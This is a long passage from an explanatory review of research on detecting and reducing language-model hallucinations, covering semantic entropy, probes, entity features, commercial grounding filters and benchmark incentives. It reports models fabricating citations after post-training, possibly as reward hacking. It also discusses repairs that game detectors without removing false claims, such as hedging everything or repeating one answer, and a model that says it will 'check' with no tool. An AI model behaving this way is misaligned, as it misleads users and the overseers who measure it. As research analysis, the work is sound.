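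*HACK* found that the frequency of such errors depends on the sampling temperature, and larger models may make relatively more of them. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.92 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.72 with Llama 3.3 70B, and perplexity's fell from 0.91 to 0.79. Self-evaluation barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.86. One would expect this pattern if the larger model knew more of the answers and repeated its remaining mistakes more confidently. But the two models differ in more than size, and AUROC alone doesn't measure how consistent the errors were.

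Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues had models give a confidence score with each answer, and models from several families consistently gave high scores to wrong answers. When a model had already said it didn't know, its score was almost always near zero, so the score added little to the answer itself.

A probe trained on correctness could in principle catch self-consistent errors, but it is harder to establish whether it does in practice. The direct test would keep only questions on which all samples agree and measure how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones. Obeso and colleagues' TriviaQA test came close, because it left out questions that a model got right only some of the time. But semantic entropy still performed well on it, so many of the wrong answers must have varied from sample to sample. Even on the stricter test,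 a probe could score well by detecting topics on which the model tends to give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long answer, earlier text can also make a false claim look certain. If a biography wrongly states that a chemist grew up in Vienna, "She studied at the University of Vienna" becomes a likely next sentence. The model may have been uncertain when it first wrote "Vienna", but it generates the later sentence with that word already in its context.

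In the single-author preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured this effect in long factual answers from the Qwen3 family. He checked each claim against the web and compared semantic entropy on the first false claim in a run with semantic entropy on false claims that directly followed another false claim.

| Model | Mean semantic entropy, first false claim | Mean semantic entropy, following false claims | Difference |
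|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

There were also nearly four times as many later claims in a run (10,900) as first claims (2,858). A detector that works well on the first false claim in a run can therefore miss a large part of the false claims in a text.

Chakrabarti offers an explanation based on the model's next-token entropy and on how far its probabilities differ from those of a larger model. Both rise at the first false claim. The entropy then halves within one token, because the next words are easy to predict again, but the difference from the larger model takes three to five tokens to halve. During that interval, the smaller model continues with low entropy from a premise that the larger one treats as doubtful, so a detector that uses only the smaller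 model's probabilities has no signal of the error.

False claims also tended to come in runs, and more so in larger models. For Qwen3 8B, the chance that the next claim was false was 29% after a true claim and about half, or 1.7 times as high, after a false one. For the 0.6B model, a false claim raised the chance by only 8%. Some of this clustering may occur because the model has little information about the topic of a passage, such as someone's minor awards, and not because earlier errors lead to later ones. Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mix true and false claims, which controls for the difficulty of the subject as a whole but not for the difficulty of a single passage.

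He also intervened during generation. Whenever the smaller model's disagreement with the larger one passed a threshold, he reduced the spread of that disagreement across the possible next tokens while keeping its average fixed. This cut later false claims by 35–74% across six models from three families. Applying it only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the second errors. These results are stronger evidence than the clustering, but the intervention uses the larger model's probabilities at every step, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge and not from breaking the chain of errors.

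The preprint's title overstates its results. In one test, the share of Qwen3 32B's claims that were false rose from 11% to about 28% over the course of an answer, a relative increase of 153%. The 0.6B model's share rose from 63% to about 72%, a relative increase of only 14%. The larger model deteriorated faster, but it was far more accurate at the end of its answers than the smaller one was at the start.

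A more important gap in the entropy result is that it compares false claims only with other false claims. Semantic entropy may fall by a similar amount on true claims later in a text, because the context narrows what the model might say next. If so, a detector could still rank false claims above true ones. A fixed threshold would miss more false claims, but one adjusted for position might not. Showing that the detector gets worse later in a text would require the AUROC for claims at each position.

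The effect could also weaken the version of semantic entropy that Farquhar and colleagues designed for biographies, because the prompt for each question about a claim includes the earlier text. If that text wrongly places the chemist in Vienna, the model may answer "the University of Vienna" every time. Asking the questions without the earlier text would remove the false premise, but some claims would then need rewriting to make clear who or what they are about.

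## Whether a detector reads what the model knows

A detector can predict errors without reading anything the model knows. If a probe flags an invented title for Kalai's dissertation, it may have detected the model's uncertainty about that title, or it may only have learned that the model usually answers questions about dissertations incorrectly. Either would raise its AUROC. There are three possible claims about a detector's signal, each harder to establish than the last.

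| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The signal predicts errors. | It ranks wrong answers above right ones on new, graded data. |
| The signal reflects the model's own knowledge or doubt. | It still separates right from wrong answers when topic, phrasing and difficulty can't. |
| The model uses the signal when it answers. | Changing the signal inside the model, by amounts that occur naturally, changes the answer. |

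Most of the detectors described so far predict errors, at least on questions like those in their training data, but the evidence for the two stronger claims is much more mixed.

### Where the error information sits

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes at every layer and at many tokens to find where a model's activations carry information about errors. Earlier detectors often used the last token of the answer, but in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the important token is "Hartford". Moving the probe from the end of the text to the end of the exact answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA with Mistral 7B Instruct, and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths questions. With Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, the gain was only 0.02.

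For Mistral on TriviaQA, a probe scored 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. That score may largely reflect how hard the question is. The rise to 0.85 means the probe also detects something about the particular answer.

### Does the signal carry over to other tasks?

If a probe detects the model's doubt, one might expect it to work on maths as well as trivia. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. The transferred probes rarely beat a score based on the lowest token probability in the exact answer, which needs no training. This comparison is more useful than checking whether a probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5. They scored each probe in whichever direction worked better, so a value slightly above 0.5 is weak evidence of transfer.

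Probes transferred better between datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several notions of truth, each tied to a skill. But each probe might also have learned shortcuts that work only on its own dataset. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) had already found a similar failure in tasks where the output must agree with a given text. It left open whether the probes had learned such shortcuts or whether no consistent signal of hallucination exists.

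Later detectors transferred better. Zhang and colleagues' detectors lost only about a tenth of their AUROC between question-answering datasets, and Obeso and colleagues' probes for false entities also worked on maths. Varied training data may help a probe find a broader signal. But even good transfer doesn't show that the probe detects doubt. Obscure subjects are hard in every trivia dataset, so a probe that detected only obscurity would also transfer between these datasets.

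### Recall and truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and reflect much less about whether the answer is true. Suppose Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in a model's training data. The model may wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace, using the same association that would give the right answer about where he lived before his presidency. Its activations may look much the same for both answers.

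To test this, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They called the error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it was smaller. Unassociated errors are closer to the usual idea of confabulation. Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated.

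They then measured how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The first three signals in the table are probes trained on graded answers.

| Signal (AUROC) | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
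| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The last row uses page views and no information from the model. Page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes, and on Mistral they beat the probe at the subject's name. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 could therefore be detecting mostly how well known a subject is. But models know more about popular subjects, so even a perfect measure of the model's knowledge would often agree with page views. Comparing right and wrong answers about equally popular subjects could separate the two explanations.

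The associated errors come close to that comparison, because page views don't separate them from correct answers. The best probe scores only 0.69 on these errors for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. These scores seem a fairer estimate of how much hidden states reveal about truth once popularity no longer helps. Some of the remaining signal could come from the type of question, if the models answer some types better than others.

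The contrast between the two kinds of error partly reflects how Cheang and colleagues sorted them. They selected the unassociated errors for their weak dependence on the subject, so any detector sensitive to that dependence will tend to separate them from correct answers. However, directly corrupting the hidden states, a test that played no part in the sorting, also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. Orgad and colleagues found something comparable when they sampled 30 answers per TriviaQA question and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers. The probes identified questions with many different answers well (0.84 to 0.90) but did poorly on questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

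Associated errors matter more in practice than their 16% share suggests, because they are concentrated on popular subjects. For the least-viewed subjects, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed subjects, 14% were associated and 34% unassociated, so nearly three in ten errors were the kind that probes detect poorly.

### Facts a model encodes but does not state

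Topic and difficulty can't explain why a probe scores one answer higher than another when both answer the same question. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) use such comparisons to define how well a model knows a fact. They pair every right answer with every wrong one, and K is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability of the answer or P(True), or from a linear probe on its hidden states. If the probe gives a higher K than any output-based score, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

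One study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave the wrong answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. There were two acceptable answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of an acceptable answer and a wrong one. The answer probabilities ranked the acceptable answer higher in three pairs (K = 0.375), P(True) did so in five (0.625) and the probe did so in all eight (1.0).

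The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. This is the strongest evidence that a probe can read something about the answer itself. But the probe may still be a poor detector. In the Volvo example, its highest score was only 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate, including the right ones.

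For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the model always got wrong. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking would put the correct answer first one time in six if there were only five wrong candidates. Given the number of samples, most questions probably had far more than five, and with 99 the chance would be one in 100.

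The probe may also have learned to favour cleanly written names, because the right answers in its training data came from greedy decoding and the wrong ones from sampling at high temperature. That could have helped it with the hand-added answers, which came from a database. This could account for some of the 9%, but probably not for the whole gap in K, since many of the sampled wrong answers are also well-formed names.

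Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Orgad and colleagues saw gains of 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions when a probe chose among 30 samples. However, one of these groups contained questions that the model mostly got wrong but answered correctly at least once. The most common answer in that group is nearly always wrong, so choosing a less common one seldom lowers accuracy.

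### Features for known and unknown entities

None of these experiments shows whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. To test that, researchers change the model's activations and see how its answers change. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. These directions, called features, often have recognizable meanings.

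In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma 2 that distinguish known from unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. The best features worked across all four types. One was active on real titles such as "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on invented ones such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

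The researchers then steered the model by adding a feature's direction, d, to the hidden state, h:

h′ = h + αd

They set α to about twice the usual length of the hidden state. Adding the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. In one example, it also made the model decline a question about a famous player. Adding the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, but it reduced refusals only slightly across the test questions. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

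Part of the mechanism seems to involve attention heads that use an entity's name to retrieve facts about it. These heads attend less to names the model doesn't recognize, and adding the unknown-entity feature lowered their attention even to known names. The researchers also changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This result is better evidence that the model depends on the direction than the effect of adding the feature, because it comes from removing something from the model instead of adding a large artificial signal.

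Anthropic's 2025 circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a related mechanism. By default, the model tends to decline to answer, but features for known entities suppress that tendency. The study suggests that hallucinations often occur when these features suppress it by mistake. For example, a model might recognize Adam Kalai's name without having stored the title of his dissertation.

### Steering is not the same as use

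Pushing a feature's value far enough can change a model's behaviour through computations it doesn't normally perform. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore retested Ferrando and colleagues' features with values that occur on real questions. They paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a feature's value from one to the other. Giving a known-entity question the value from an unknown-entity question tests whether that value is enough to cause abstention. Copying in the other direction tests whether abstention depends on that value.

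They measure each effect as a share of the natural difference between the two kinds of question. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of questions about known ones. If the copied value raises the 10% to 12%, it reproduces 2 of the 50 percentage points, or 4% of the difference.

Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect in Gemma 2 2B, but only when they pushed the unknown-entity feature beyond its natural range. Within that range, abstention barely changed, and copying values between prompts transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference. The known-entity feature also had little effect. Gemma answered more accurately when a prompt used an entity's common name instead of a rare alias, but giving the alias prompt the feature value from the common name did not recover that accuracy. The method can detect effects, since a separate direction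 for refusing instructions did change behaviour at natural values.

They also tested the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown entities, a direction much like one a linear probe would learn. In Llama 3.1 8B, inserting the value for unknown entities had a strong effect, but removing it did little. In Gemma, removal had the stronger effect and insertion did little. Weak removal effects are hard to interpret because other parts of the model may carry the same information.

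Che and Li's results weaken the case that models normally rely on the published entity features, but don't rule it out. Ferrando and colleagues' change to the weights still had a large effect, though it also removed anything else the model writes along that direction. Che and Li also cite a 2026 replication on Qwen in which removing several features together increased hallucination, which suggests these features may matter more as a group.

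*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports an intervention on such a group, the 20 features most strongly linked to uncertainty. When the researchers tripled these features' activations on 82 questions that the model had answered wrongly instead of abstaining, 30 answers changed to "I don't know". Suppressing the same features removed expressed uncertainty from answers that had correctly included it. But the researchers boosted the features only on errors, so the test doesn't show how many correct answers would also have turned into abstentions. The features might control the wording of uncertainty and carry little information about what the model knows.

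### Why a model can hold the signal and still assert the falsehood

Sometimes a model's internal signals barely distinguish an error from correct recall, which leaves the model little basis for refusing to answer. When Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised refusals on new ones to only 33%.

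Another explanation is that a model chooses an answer one token at a time, but the information that best separates right from wrong appears once the answer is there to evaluate. Orgad and colleagues found it at the exact answer tokens. Recognizing a right answer may also be easier than producing one. In an example from Gekhman and colleagues, Gemma gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", a P(True) of 0.98 when shown it, but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gemma gave the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same score, so its scores for finished answers were unreliable too. Still, P(True) beat the answer probabilities for all three models, which supports the idea that recognizing a right answer is easier.

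The signal can also affect the model's output scores without being strong enough to change what it writes. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a model's scores for its first token and subtracted the highest score for any token that would start an abstention from the highest score for any token that would start an answer. Across ten models and three benchmarks, this margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. For example, if the margin is typically 6 on answerable questions and 2 on unanswerable ones, it clearly distinguishes them, but the model answers both because both margins are positive.

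Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to early layers that build up a preference for answering and later ones that correct it too weakly. One of their own tests casts doubt on this account. Amplifying the components they call abstention-promoting, even 1,000 times, hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models answered. Components are classed this way if switching them off helps separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so some may promote abstention on the wrong questions. More convincingly, a small classifier trained on the circuit's activations was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at deciding whether to abstain, and the gain carried over to new benchmarks. This suggests that some useful information is lost before the output. However, these benchmarks use questions that have no definitive answer or lack the necessary evidence, not questions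 about real facts that the model hasn't stored.

Finally, ordinary training may not teach a model to use what it can detect about its own limits. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether to attempt a maths problem or pass it to a stronger system. They scored the decisions by macro F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms for both choices and equals 1.0 when every decision is correct. Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, scored 0.53 and 0.51 when only prompted, while a probe on the question scored 0.70 and 0.71. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate predictions of success raised the models' own scores to 0.84 and 0.85 without reducing their ability to solve problems.

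The trained models usually wrote a rationale before deciding, which could have let them work out part of the problem, but versions that stated the decision first did about as well. The models evidently had, or could easily learn, a usable estimate of their own ability that they didn't report when prompted. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that developers' grading rewards guessing. However, success at maths may be easier to predict than recall of an isolated fact.

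### What each kind of detector has earned

| Detector | Predicts errors | Reflects the model's knowledge or doubt | The model uses the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and token probabilities | Yes, but not errors the model repeats confidently | Yes for doubt about what to say, though ambiguous questions and alternative wordings can also raise the score | The model draws its answers from these probabilities, but the spread need not affect whether it abstains |
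| Semantic entropy probes | Yes, with mixed results on new data | Partly; Kossen and colleagues' probe reported less uncertainty when the prompt contained the answer | Not shown |
| Probes trained on correctness or truth | Yes, often best on familiar data | Partly; they can rank answers to the same question, but they detect recall better than truth | Not shown |
| Attention-based detectors | Yes | Weak evidence; they nearly fail on associated errors | Not shown |
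| Entity and uncertainty features | Moderately; one uncertainty feature reached an AUROC of 0.73 | Partly; entity features track whether the model can recall facts about a subject | Steering works, but natural values of the entity features have little effect |

It is easiest to argue that semantic entropy measures the model's own doubt, because it is computed from the model's answers. Correctness probes can detect more, including some knowledge the model never expresses, but it is harder to tell what they measure. Che and Li ran the closest test of whether a model uses a direction like a probe's. They used the average difference between known and unknown entities and found opposite patterns in Llama and Gemma.

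## Which repairs a text filter or an internal detector would reward

A company whose chatbot invents dissertation titles can check the chatbot's output before users see it, or change the model so that it invents fewer titles. If the company measures progress with a detector, the choice of detector affects which repair looks better. Some repairs stop one kind of detector from flagging false titles even though all of those titles remain in the output.

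### How text filters work in products

Amazon and Microsoft both sell filters that compare an answer with source documents. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers its filter on Bedrock, a service for running language models. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the customer must provide a reference source and the user's question. The filter scores the answer for grounding (how well the source supports it) and for relevance to the question. If an answer fails, the filter either blocks it and shows a preset message or lets it through and only reports the detection, according to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*. Customers choose the thresholds, and higher thresholds block more answers. The example in AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* uses 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance.

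Microsoft fine-tuned a language model to decide whether a source document supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The filter highlights unsupported passages and can rewrite them in real time if the customer wants. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an answer gives the latest product as "SuperWidget v2.1", the source gives v2.2, and the filter changes the answer to match. If the source is out of date, the rewritten answer will be wrong too. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that Microsoft doesn't guarantee perfect results. Neither company's filter would catch a false title for Kalai's dissertation unless someone supplied a document with the real one.

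Another kind of filter uses a second model to judge the answer. Microsoft says developers who did this missed too many unsupported claims, though it was promoting its own replacement. That replacement still used a GPT-4 Turbo model for an optional mode that explains each flag, which takes longer and costs extra, according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*. Cherif notes that a judge can also hallucinate. Without a document to check against, the judge can only compare the answer with its own stored knowledge, and two models trained on similar text may share a misconception.

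Consistency checks such as SelfCheckGPT need several answers to the same question but no documents. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of checking one answer against others: word frequencies, a model trained to judge entailment, and a prompted language model. All three did well on biographies. On competition maths problems, they caught wrong solutions but had trouble recognizing right ones. Catching wrong solutions was the easy part of this test, because a check that rejected every solution would have been right 86% of the time, the share in which GPT-4o had made errors.

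Finally, a developer can add rules that block or soften answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combines an instruction to abstain with a gate that stops unsupported answers. The gate seems to have added very little on a 50-question test. The combination cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's hallucination rate from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the instruction alone brought the rate to zero, but it also made them decline 10% of the questions they could have answered.

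Softening is even easier, since a rule can put "I may be wrong, but" in front of any answer. But a hedge helps readers only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked. Using these hedges to detect errors gave an AUROC of only 0.56. A rule that hedges every answer would lower that to 0.5, which is chance.

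### Why companies use them

Filters make commercial sense. They are cheap compared with training, they work as soon as a developer switches them on, and they remove errors that users would otherwise see and complain about. Microsoft describes its mode without explanations as fast and easy to embed in online applications. A company can also keep the same filter when it changes models. Many companies rent the model they build on, so they can't read its activations and often can't retrain it. Their main options are filters, prompts and better documents.

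Sometimes a repair outside the model is also the right one. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), writing from a Canadian bank, argue in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that the repair should fit the cause. If a model gives an old interest rate because its training data is out of date, giving it the current figure is better than retraining it. But a company that measures only visible errors has little reason to look for the cause. Once a filter hides the false dissertation titles, users stop making the complaints that might have led to a deeper repair.

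### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmark scores create another incentive, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no such credit. The tenth, WildBench, has a rubric that may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The average score for a guess with probability p of being right is then

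p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula). A guess that is 60% likely to be right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) presents the argument with new experiments. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the questions. When the prompt for both models stated that abstaining would earn no credit, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 21.8% to 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test was therefore due to its willingness to abstain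 rather than a lack of knowledge.

The researchers also tried a simple repair on four frontier models. Each model answered each question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Accuracy fell for all four, by 3 to 13 percentage points. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its share of wrong answers, calculated from the reported scores, fell from about 44% to 14%. An accuracy-only leaderboard would show the 7-point loss but not the 30-point drop in errors. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

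*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that better calibration does not correct errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. A model that is 95% sure of a false title will still give it when the confidence threshold for answering is 75%. Changing the benchmarks may also not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their preferences inherit this bias.

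It is also hard to show that rewards cause the guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A scorer that used only surface features, such as the number of citations, rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. This is what one would expect if training rewarded answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. He also acknowledges that the models may have just learned to follow requests for citations, and concludes that proof would require changing the reward during training.

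*KARL* (2026) describes such a change, though for factual questions rather than citations. When two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters were rewarded only for correct answers, they stopped abstaining altogether, which is good evidence for Kalai and colleagues' account. But existing methods that rewarded abstention reduced accuracy considerably, and in one unstable setting the model soon declined every question. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports better results from penalizing misplaced confidence and adjusting the reward for abstaining. This raised precision and cut calibration error by about 31% on average in models of similar size.

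### Five repairs to the same thousand answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, getting 800 right and confabulating the other 200. The table compares five repairs. All of its numbers are invented, under these assumptions:

- Each detector initially flags 70% of the false answers and 5% of the right ones, which makes 140 + 40 = 180 flags.
- The text filter compares answers with documents and checks only plain assertions, so it ignores hedged ones.
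- Semantic entropy and the probe run on the model itself, before any filter changes its answers.
- The probe catches only 35% of false answers that the model gives consistently, since probes did worse on such errors in earlier studies.
- Abstention training makes the model decline 160 questions, all of which semantic entropy had flagged. It would have got 140 of them wrong and 20 right.
- The added facts correct 160 of the 200 false answers.

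| Repair | Right answers given | False claims left | Text filter flags | Semantic entropy flags | Truthfulness probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Filter the output | 760 | 60 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Hedge every answer | 800 | 200 (hedged) | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Make the model repeat one answer | 800 | 200 | 180 | 0 | 110 |
| Train it to abstain when unsure | 780 | 60 | 81 | 20 | 60 |
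| Supply the missing facts | 960 | 40 | 76 | 76 | 76 |

The ratio of seven useful abstentions to one wasted abstention comes from *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), which trained models to abstain on questions where the average log-probability of their own answer was low. The hallucination rate did not differ detectably between this method and one that used correctness labels.

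Filtering the output helps users a great deal because it removes 140 of the 200 false claims. But it doesn't change the model, so the two internal detectors still give 180 flags. The false answers return if someone switches the filter off or asks a question for which there is no document. The filter's own count of zero is meaningless because the filter has already blocked everything it would flag, and 60 false claims remain.

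Hedging every answer also brings the text filter's score to zero without removing any false claims. Scoring a model on its stated confidence wouldn't solve this because, as the *Nature* paper points out, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

When the model is trained to repeat one answer, semantic entropy detects none of its false claims, and a consistency check such as SelfCheckGPT would fail in the same way. By semantic entropy alone, this is the best repair in the table, even though all 200 false claims remain. The probe's count also falls, from 180 to 110. The 110 is a guess, because the earlier studies tested errors that models repeated without being trained to.

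The table's results for abstention depend on the assumption that the detector ignores "I don't know". But Farquhar and colleagues' version for biographies, like the detectors that Kim and colleagues tested, gives its highest scores to admissions of doubt. If every abstention counted as a flag, semantic entropy would give 20 + 160 = 180 flags, the same as before training, and the probe would give 220. A company that used either count as its target would gain nothing, or even lose, by training its model to admit that it doesn't know.

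Supplying the facts leaves the fewest false claims, but the probe flags 76 answers after this repair, compared with 60 after abstention training. Most of the 76 are false alarms on the 960 right answers, so counting flags favours a model that answers less. Kalai and colleagues note that even when a model can search for facts, a test that gives no credit for abstaining rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

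### A score that would favour deeper repairs

Correctness labels solve part of the problem. Suppose a right answer scores one point, an abstention or blocked answer scores zero, and a false answer loses three points, even with a stock hedge in front of it. Doing nothing, hedging and repetition then each score 200, filtering scores 580, abstention training 600, and supplying the facts 840. Counting only right answers would rank abstention training (780) and filtering (760) below doing nothing (800).

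This score identifies the two cosmetic repairs, but it barely distinguishes a filter from a model that has learned to abstain. The gap between them is only 20 points, and different assumptions could easily reverse it. An internal detector can distinguish the filter from abstention training if it runs on the unfiltered model, because the filter leaves both internal counts at 180, while abstention training reduces them to 20 and 60.

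The detector therefore works best as a second measurement alongside the labelled score. A company should get credit for a drop in flags only if the model also gives fewer false answers to fresh, labelled questions, whether by answering correctly or by abstaining. The company should also recalculate the detector's AUROC after each repair. If the model always repeats one answer, every question has an entropy of zero and the AUROC falls to 0.5, which shows that the low flag count is no longer meaningful. Abstentions should stay out of the flag count, but the labelled score should still record how many correct answers the model has lost by abstaining, because otherwise a model that declined every question would score perfectly.

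Even this combination would not show whether the model had learned the missing facts or was reading them from documents in the prompt. Learning the facts and reading them both reduce semantic entropy, as Kossen and colleagues' experiment with passages showed. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to ask the questions again without the documents.

### Auditing without the weights

An outside auditor with ordinary access to a model can calculate most of this score. The auditor needs private questions with known answers, a stated penalty for errors and enough queries to compute discrete semantic entropy. Rewording the questions would help catch a model that has learned to give the same answer whenever it sees a particular wording.

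Kalai and colleagues suggest another check that uses only the model's outputs. The tester asks the same questions at several thresholds and sees whether the model adjusts. At a threshold of 0.9, more than 90% of the answers it gives should be right. Without the repair, all four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment failed this test, with negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, so the models would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

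A hidden filter is harder to detect from outside. A blocked answer can look like an abstention, although a filter with a fixed threshold would not become stricter when the question states a higher penalty. A customer who controls the filter can see the answers it would block. On Bedrock, for example, the customer can set the filter to report without blocking and get both the original answer and the flag. An auditor who sees only the finished product would need the company to provide the unfiltered model.

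A truthfulness probe requires still more cooperation, because it needs the model's activations. Pesaranghader and Li therefore expect internal monitoring to appeal more to in-house teams than to external validators. Obeso and colleagues' transfer results suggest that an auditor could run a probe on an open model as it reads the closed model's answers, but this would check the text, not the internal state of the model that wrote it. To check that state, the auditor would need the company to share activations, or to run the auditor's questions itself and return the probe's scores. If the company ran the probe, the auditor would also need evidence that the company had trained it properly and applied it to the model it sells.

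## Training a model on a probe's verdict

A developer who can score a model's repairs with a probe can also train the model on those scores. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A feature reward is computed from a probe's reading of activations. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, used feature rewards to train Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. Its paper *Features as Rewards* (February 2026) reports 58% fewer hallucinations.

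Goodfire rewarded the model for repairing claims that a probe had flagged. In one example, the model calls Babe Ruth a "12-time World Series champion". After a probe flags the claim, the model adds "actually, let me check that" and gives the right number, seven. The false claim stays in the text, followed by the correction. The model has no search tool, so it doesn't check anything.

### Probes for claims and probes for repairs

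To get training data, the researchers had Gemma answer each of about 21,000 prompts from Obeso and colleagues' dataset of long factual questions four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extracted about 5 million claims from the answers and checked each one twice with web search. It found support for 65% of the claims and rejected 23%. For the other 12%, it found too little information or its two checks disagreed. Obeso and colleagues counted claims with too little information as hallucinated, but Goodfire counted only the rejected ones.

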